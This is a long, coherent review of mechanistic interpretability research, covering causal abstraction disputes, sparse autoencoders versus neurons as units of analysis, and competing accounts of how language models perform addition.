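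Wu and colleagues, who had reached about 85% on Alpaca, also object that Makelov and colleagues have found nothing if their patch switches only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a job, so one can matter without switching the answer on its own. On average, GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would lower this to roughly 6 to 1, a real but modest effect. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that change a recalled fact, training each on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

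The two teams agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Geiger also became a co-author of the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov's paper. The remaining dispute is whether a route that the model never uses by itself belongs in an explanation. It belongs there if the goal is to predict what a patch will do, but including it seems wrong if the goal is to explain how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. The advice to search in the residual stream and then check which components read the direction is sound in both cases.

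### An alignment that fits any network

DAS looks for a rotation that isolates each variable of a causal model, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and networks may store some variables in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues at ETH Zurich and EPFL proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this restriction, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The proof needs a few conditions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different vectors in each layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some vector that leads to it.

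The addition network from Stanford's account shows how this can happen. If 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 produce different vectors, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, identifying the problem from its vector and supplying the ones-digit sum. After the swap, the map only has to return some vector for which the network answers 37. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computed a ones-digit sum, because the map supplied it.

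Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the names task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest Pythia began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. A rotation's fit improved roughly in step with the model's ability at the task.

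This revives the old dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Tiago Pimentel, who in 2020 wanted probes to be as powerful as possible, supervised the new study. The team concludes that researchers now have no principled way to decide how powerful an alignment map may be. It leans towards rotations for this task but admits it can't formally justify this preference.

Part of the answer is in the study itself. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A lookup table has no entries for names that weren't in its training set. Similarly, in Stanford's experiment on Alpaca, only the trained model's alignment carried over to new price ranges. But Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test examples isn't enough, and the test inputs have to differ from the training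 inputs in some way that matters.

### Two explanations of one tiny network

Even with simple maps, several explanations may pass the same test. Take a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. This invented network computes it with two neurons:

$$n_1 = A + B \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\ A + B - 0.5) \qquad \text{output} = 3n_1 - 4n_2$$

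| A | B | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher counts $n_1$ as "on" above 0.5 and $n_2$ as "on" above 1. Then $n_1$ means "A or B", $n_2$ means "A and B", and the network outputs yes when $n_1$ is on and $n_2$ is off. Another researcher puts the thresholds at 1.5 and 0.25. Then $n_1$ means "A and B", $n_2$ means "A or B", and the network outputs yes when $n_2$ is on and $n_1$ is off. Both accounts match every row of the table, but they swap the meanings of the two neurons.

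In this case, we can decide between the two accounts with a swap. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but replace $n_1$ with its value from (1, 1), which is 2. The output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is a yes if anything above 0.5 counts as one. The first researcher predicted yes, because "A or B" is still on and "A and B" is still off. The second predicted no. The first account also correctly predicts the result of every other single-neuron swap.

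Swapping activations between inputs doesn't always reveal where a network stores a value. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, patching unit 3 and patching the direction between units 1 and 2 give the same output for every pair of inputs, so you can't tell from a perfect score on swaps which one holds the number.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues in Grenoble counted how many explanations fit the same small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms fit. As the layers grew from two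 neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms.

The huge numbers come from the weaker test, which checks only ordinary inputs, as the table above does, and they include accounts that hardly differ. In one circuit from a similar network, the first two readings reduce to the same rule once you drop a redundant step. Still, under 2% of the networks had only one perfect location for an algorithm, so swaps reduce the problem without removing it.

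Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. A language model has far more tasks to learn, but also far more neurons. The only larger network Méloux and colleagues checked was a somewhat larger one that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

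They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which account is true. Unlike the two forms of mechanics, though, the two accounts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ make different predictions about what happens after a swap.

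### Systems whose workings are known

Neuroscientists have faced a similar worry about their own methods. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose design is fully known. They treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, as the chip's behaviours, disabled its transistors one at a time, and found some that stopped one game but not the others. Each of these transistors does a small part of some general operation that the game needs, but a researcher who didn't know the design might have wrongly called some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The techniques revealed structure in the data, but not the arithmetic units and registers that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

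This is a warning for every group that disables units, including Bau's, whose classifier depended on 20 units to recognise ski resorts. That experiment showed that the classifier needs those units, but not what they compute. However, a microprocessor is very unlike a brain, so a method could fail on one and work on the other. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and David Bau therefore proposed in 2023 that researchers test neuroscience's methods on artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, as brains do, but are much easier to record and intervene on. Nobody knows the full workings of most trained networks either, so a real test needs a network with a mechanism that someone has deliberately put there.

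The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that researchers should coordinate several strategies of discovery, as biologists do. To explain how a cell does something, a biologist identifies the parts, finds out what each one does, and works out how they are organised, which takes more than one experiment. A swap may show that a direction matters without showing which component writes it, so evidence from the attention heads that write and read it adds something that more swaps wouldn't. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. For example, a probe and distributed alignment search (DAS) may find the same direction simply because both look for directions.

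### A shared benchmark

In 2025 several of the rival groups agreed on a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*). Its contributors came from the Technion, Northeastern, Stanford, MIT, Brown, Amsterdam and ETH Zurich, among others. It covers four tasks (choosing between names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Llama with 8 billion parameters.

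In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. The faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in the full network $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything disabled. A circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Another might reach 6, and so 1.5, because it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. The second is better at the task, but the first is closer to what the model does. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for both, so Mueller and colleagues score them separately. One score rewards high values of $f$ across all sizes, and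 the other measures the average distance from 1.

In the causal variable track, a method has to find where a model stores a given variable and how to read it. The benchmark then swaps the variable and measures IIA. Mueller and colleagues keep part of the test data private. For the names task, the private part uses names that don't appear in the public data, which guards against the kind of memorising that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated.

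Attribution methods such as EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep, did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues saw the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the names task, so one of its tests resembles the microprocessor test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on this model alongside the usual ones. The table compares these scores with GPT-2's results on the same task.

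| Method | Recovers the known circuit (1 is perfect) | Distance from the full GPT-2 (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, patching in average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, patching in activations from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The version of EAP that does worst on GPT-2 recovers the known circuit better than two of the versions that look almost perfect on GPT-2. The comparison involves two models, and the differences in the first column are small, but it suggests that a method can reproduce a model's behaviour very well without being especially good at finding the true mechanism.

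The shared task was an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding variables. One team averaged three attribution methods, which raised the performance score for GPT-2 on the names task from 1.85 with EAP-IG alone to 2.11. Adding a method that learns which connections to keep raised it to 2.43. A Technion team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This lowered the distance score slightly on several tasks but raised it to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.13 or 0.14.

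For causal variables, the gains came from low-dimensional projections and from nonlinear ones. Arad and colleagues present this as progress, and the private test data make simple memorisation less likely. But Sutter and colleagues warn about this direction, because a more flexible map can itself account for more of the result. Applying the same method to a model with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from the map.

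### What would settle it

Part of the disagreement is about purpose, which no experiment can resolve. An engineer who wants to correct a wrong fact needs an edit that changes the right outputs, even if it works through a dormant pathway. A researcher who wants to predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar input needs to identify the pathway the model normally uses.

For the researcher's purpose, one could compare the standards by how often an explanation that meets each one turns out to be true. The most direct way would be to build many networks with known mechanisms, using different tasks and designs, and have each group explain them without seeing the answers. MIB's single known circuit is a start, but a mechanism that researchers train into a small network may be tidier than one that a language model learns by itself.

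Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary model, but the groups could test one another's explanations. Each group would predict the results of interventions it hadn't used to find its explanation, on new kinds of input, with a random network as a control. An account based on a successful edit would have to predict the results of swaps, and a causal model that fits the swaps would have to predict what happens when someone removes a component or trains the model further. The groups should test rival accounts on interventions for which their predictions differ, such as the swap of $n_1$. If two accounts make the same predictions for every intervention anyone can devise, researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

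## Are the right units neurons, directions or learned features?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network before they can swap or remove one. A bad choice can make a correct explanation too long to read. Bau's team removed neurons, the Stanford group swaps directions, and others train a second network to find the parts.

### More features than neurons

Researchers usually give up on neurons as units because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. If one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, we can't tell from a circuit that includes it which of the two the network is using. Anthropic and Harvard researchers (2022) reported that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in language models. The leading explanation was superposition, in which features overlap. According to Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*,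 simple networks trained on toy tasks often store more features than they have neurons.

As an invented example, two neurons can store three features as directions 120° apart:

$$v_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0) \qquad v_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad v_{\text{boat}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A car of strength 2 gives the activations (−1, 1.73). To compute a feature's strength, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero. This gives 2 for the car and −1, which becomes 0, for each of the other two features. But a car and a boat, both of strength 2, together give (−2, 0), and the layer computes a strength of only 1 for each. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

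But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. Two such features in two neurons don't overlap, yet each neuron may respond to both features. A rotation is enough to separate them, whereas the three features above need a larger dictionary. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence for superposition.

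### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn that dictionary from a model's activations. For an activation vector $x$, it first computes how strongly each feature is present, then rebuilds the vector from the features:

$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $v_i$ and the constants to minimise the same loss as in sparse coding:

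$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the SAE has to describe the car's activations, (−1, 1.73). It could use the neurons' own axes, or it could use the car direction:

| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron axes, at strengths 1 and 1.73 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| "Car", at strength 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
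| "Car", at strength 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The loss favours the car direction because one feature can represent what would otherwise take two axes. It also favours a strength slightly below the true one, so an SAE with this penalty makes small errors even if its dictionary is perfect.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), from Northeastern, the Technion and MIT, made the strongest case for learned features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, giving each SAE 64 times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. They treated each feature as a component of the model and estimated its effect by averaging slopes, much as EAP-IG does. Because the SAEs missed 1–15% of the variation in the activations, they also counted each SAE's error as a component.

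They looked for circuits that choose the right verb after texts such as "The athlete that the managers like". In circuits of learned features, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others carried this information past the clause "that the managers like".

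The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because an error component can contain a lot of information that nobody has interpreted. When the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell severely. They kept the circuit for the sentence about the athlete small enough to label by hand, and it had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Their second experiment is more persuasive because it put the features to use. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, read the texts that activated each one and the words it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. They removed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male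 and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender (50% is ideal) | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

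The researchers couldn't interpret enough neurons to repeat the procedure with them, so they used labels from the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. Even with this help, removing neurons worked less well than removing learned features. Repairing the classifier with features didn't require labelled examples of male nurses or knowing in advance that gender was the problem. This is one task in a very small model, but it shows an advantage of an unsupervised dictionary over a probe, which can only look for a property chosen in advance.

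Marks and colleagues also found circuits for thousands of groups of predictions that Michaud's quanta search had collected automatically. In one group, the model predicted "4" after a text containing "A3" and then "A". One feature copied information from the 3, and another supplied the next number.

### Tests against simple baselines

Features that make sense to a reader are weak evidence by themselves. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this result to the plausible explanations that SAEs and other methods produce for networks with random weights. Two university teams therefore asked whether SAEs do anything useful that simpler methods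 can't.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering and concept detection at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The Stanford team, which included Potts and worked with Geiger, took 500 concepts for each layer from a public list of labels for SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages expressing each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half of them without the concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, which used related words in a different sense.

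For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. Another language model scored the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer full of the right concept gets 0 if it ignores the instruction. These are the averages over the four layers:

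| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

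SAEs did worse at both detection and steering than methods that need much less compute, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own feature labels. Using the training examples to choose features fixed most of the detection problem but didn't help with steering. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for the linear probe, as it was in Marks and Tegmark's work on truth. The detection scores are somewhat suspect, since a method that only counted words reached 0.914 without looking inside the model.

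In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT tested probes built on SAE features, using 113 classification datasets and four conditions that made the task harder: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A short list of meaningful features ought to help most in such conditions, because it gives a probe fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes and picking the most promising method for each dataset didn't consistently improve the results. SAEs also helped reveal spurious correlations and bad labels, but simple methods without SAEs could do about as well. The shared benchmark MIB likewise found SAE features no better than neurons at locating causal variables.

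Defenders of SAEs can attribute part of the AxBench result to the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often described single words and missed more abstract concepts. For the smaller Gemma, they also had to use SAEs trained on an earlier version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. That is a large improvement, but LoRA had scored 0.615 on AxBench, behind prompting, and the new procedure needs supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

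A better defence of SAEs is that researchers in both studies mostly supplied the concept in advance. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, as with the biased classifier. Wu and colleagues accept that their supervised methods can't find unknown concepts. The MIT results on spurious correlations suggest that simple methods may compete with SAEs there too.

### Is a feature always one straight direction?

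Both SAEs and linear probes look for features as single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT found a counterexample in the days of the week, which several language models represent in a circle. With Monday at 0°, the positions are roughly:

$$\text{Mon} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{Tue} = (0.62,\ 0.78) \qquad \text{Sun} = (0.62,\ -0.78)$$

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate on the circle of days, so neither axis can be interpreted alone. An SAE may give each day its own direction, which is accurate enough but hides the order of the days. The MIT researchers still used SAEs to find the circle, by grouping features with similar directions and examining each group together.

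They then patched the circle in Mistral and Llama models that were answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed, so the models use the circle. But the models may not add by moving around it, since the Northeastern study of months found a Llama model that had a circle but added with 28 neurons.

One can still isolate a circular feature by choosing two directions instead of one. Róbert Csordás and colleagues at Stanford found an encoding for which no choice of directions works. They trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the item at each position at a different scale. Similarly, the number 3.72 could store the sequence 3, 7, 2. All three digits lie on one line, so no direction contains only the 7. To read the 7, one has to remove the 3 and then magnify what is left.

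The researchers could predict and change individual items by learning the scale for each position, which confirmed that the networks used this code. Larger networks in the same study stored items along separate directions. The result refutes the claim that networks use only directions, but a shortage of space may be why some use other codes. Transformers also depend less on packing a sequence into one vector, because attention gives them access to earlier positions.

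Lubana, Rager and colleagues, including Wattenberg, Viégas, Fel and Ba from the Harvard groups, object to a different assumption, that the concepts at one word are independent of those at the word before. SAEs assume this because their training objective ignores time and treats the vector at each word separately, so better labels wouldn't solve the problem. In real text, a topic lasts for many sentences, and the team found that the number of dimensions a model uses grows as it processes more text. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part predictable from the earlier text and a remainder that contains what is new. It correctly parsed sentences that mislead the reader at first (such as "The old man the boats", where "man" is a verb) and found the boundaries between events, while existing SAEs did poorly at both.

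### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on image models at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata blamed the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. With the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for different types of car. They did not combine more unrelated things, as they should have if superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret.

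The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay attributes many odd combinations of jobs to how neurons grow during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

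In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

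Established researchers were less impressed than many readers online. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Stanford's Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture.

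Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how neurons work together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons were readable, a list of 286,000 would be too long to work as an explanation. A single task may need far fewer, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for neurons on those grounds.

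Other evidence supports a narrower version of Cammarata's claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One Llama neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that steering with neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

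### A fair comparison

The two sides often mean different things by "neuron". Marks and colleagues used the word for any coordinate of the vectors they studied, including those in the residual stream. Cammarata and Tigges mean the units inside a feed-forward layer. Bau's rotation test showed that neurons can line up with human concepts, but only in one layer of an image network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. She does not expect this in feed-forward neurons, because overlap there would cause too much noise. If so, feed-forward neurons could be good units for studying what a layer computes, while the residual stream would still require learned features or directions.

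One could test this by repeating the experiment on professors and nurses in a larger model. The same agents would label feed-forward neurons, SAE features and random directions, with the same budget for each and without seeing the balanced data. The best units would be those whose labels let someone remove the gender bias with the least damage to the rest of the model. The test should also include a network with random weights, to show how many convincing labels the agents produce when the network has learned nothing.

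Cammarata's claim about size needs a similar test in language models, using several networks that differ only in the width of their feed-forward layers. Judges who don't know the width would decide whether neurons in the narrower networks have broader meanings or unrelated meanings. Finally, descriptions of neurons should predict their activations on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests nonsense, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A label such as "Colorado" may predict a neuron's activations well on ordinary web pages but miss what the neuron does in the cases that matter most for safety.

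## Does a model learn general procedures or many small rules?

Researchers who agree on the units can still disagree about what the units do together. A model that adds correctly might follow one procedure that works for any two numbers, or it might have learned many small rules that together cover most sums. A general procedure is more likely to work on numbers the model hasn't seen. Addition is a good test case because groups at ETH Zurich, the Technion, MIT and Northeastern have studied it in many of the same models and explained it in different ways.

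### Where the sum appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, investigated where models compute the answers to arithmetic questions. They worked mainly on GPT-J and checked their results on Pythia 2.8B and two versions of LLaMA. They gave the model questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and used causal mediation analysis, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output for a question with different numbers.

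At the last token, attention layers 11–18 and the feed-forward layers around layer 20 had large effects. To find out which held the answer, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers had much the same effect as before, so they carry the two numbers, while the effect of the feed-forward layers fell sharply, so they carry the result.

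The experiment shows where the model computes a sum, but not how. The pattern also depends on how well the model can do the arithmetic. GPT-J correctly answered under 10% of questions involving three numbers. In Pythia 2.8B, the late feed-forward layers became important for such questions only after fine-tuning had raised accuracy to about 40%.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch, Belinkov and colleagues at the Technion looked at individual neurons in those layers. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on all four arithmetic operations, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness here measures how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score, not the share of problems the circuit gets right.

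In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to perform each arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a certain remainder, or to an even first number. Each raises the right answer's score only slightly, but many of them together make it the highest. They called this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules operate in parallel, in no particular order.

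An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems the rule covers, so a neuron could count as a match even if it departed from the rule fairly often. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 points, and lowered it less on other problems.

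The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, although the team had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons together promoted the right answer slightly less. In Pythia, the rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic ability after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, so they don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

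### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They first studied how the models represent a single number $a$, and found that a straight line and four circles describe it well:

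$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^\top \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Each period $T$ has its own cosine and sine, which brings the total to nine values, and the matrix $C$ places them in the residual stream. A line with one circle would be an ordinary helix. To test the description, the researchers patched the vector it gives for a number into GPT-J in place of the real one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

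In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 copy the helices representing the two numbers being added to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14–18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and layers 19–27 convert that helix into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the problems right. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of their performance.

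Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, as some small networks do for modular addition. But they couldn't isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines two helices into one. The helix of the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other models. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix described the numbers less well than a general statistical summary of the same size.

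### One sum under both accounts

Take 36 + 59. If the model rotates, it adds the two numbers' angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The model then has to score each candidate $c$ by how well its angles match these totals. In a simplified version with equal weights, the score is

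$$\sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(95-c)}{T}$$

Under the other account, neurons detect properties of the sum and raise the score of every number that has them. In an invented example, four rules apply: the sum is between 90 and 110 (which adds 1.0 to the score), it is a multiple of 5 (0.8), it is between 80 and 96 (0.6), and it is odd (0.5).

| Candidate | Score from the circles | Score from the rules |
|---|---|---|
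| 95 | 4.00 | 2.9 |
| 85 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| 94 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 45 | 2.00 | 1.3 |

Both methods choose 95. On the circles alone, 195 would score as high as 95, so the model also needs the straight line or some other indication of the sum's size.

### Two paths in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute and follows how its features affect one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

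The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in other contexts, such as an academic citation where the model had to work out the year from a journal's volume number. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. So the model can use a rule that looks like a memorised table entry for more than written sums. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports single neurons in a Llama model that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum, so such features also occur outside Claude and without the substitute layers.

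### How far the accounts conflict

The Technion and MIT teams both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different models can't explain their disagreement, but they tested the models differently. Nikankin and colleagues looked at the problems that activate a neuron most and matched them to a list of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input over all the problems. A neuron that responds to multiples of 5 fits both descriptions, since a wave with period 5 peaks at those numbers. For sums below 100, a neuron's response to a range of results can also look like the crest of a longer wave.

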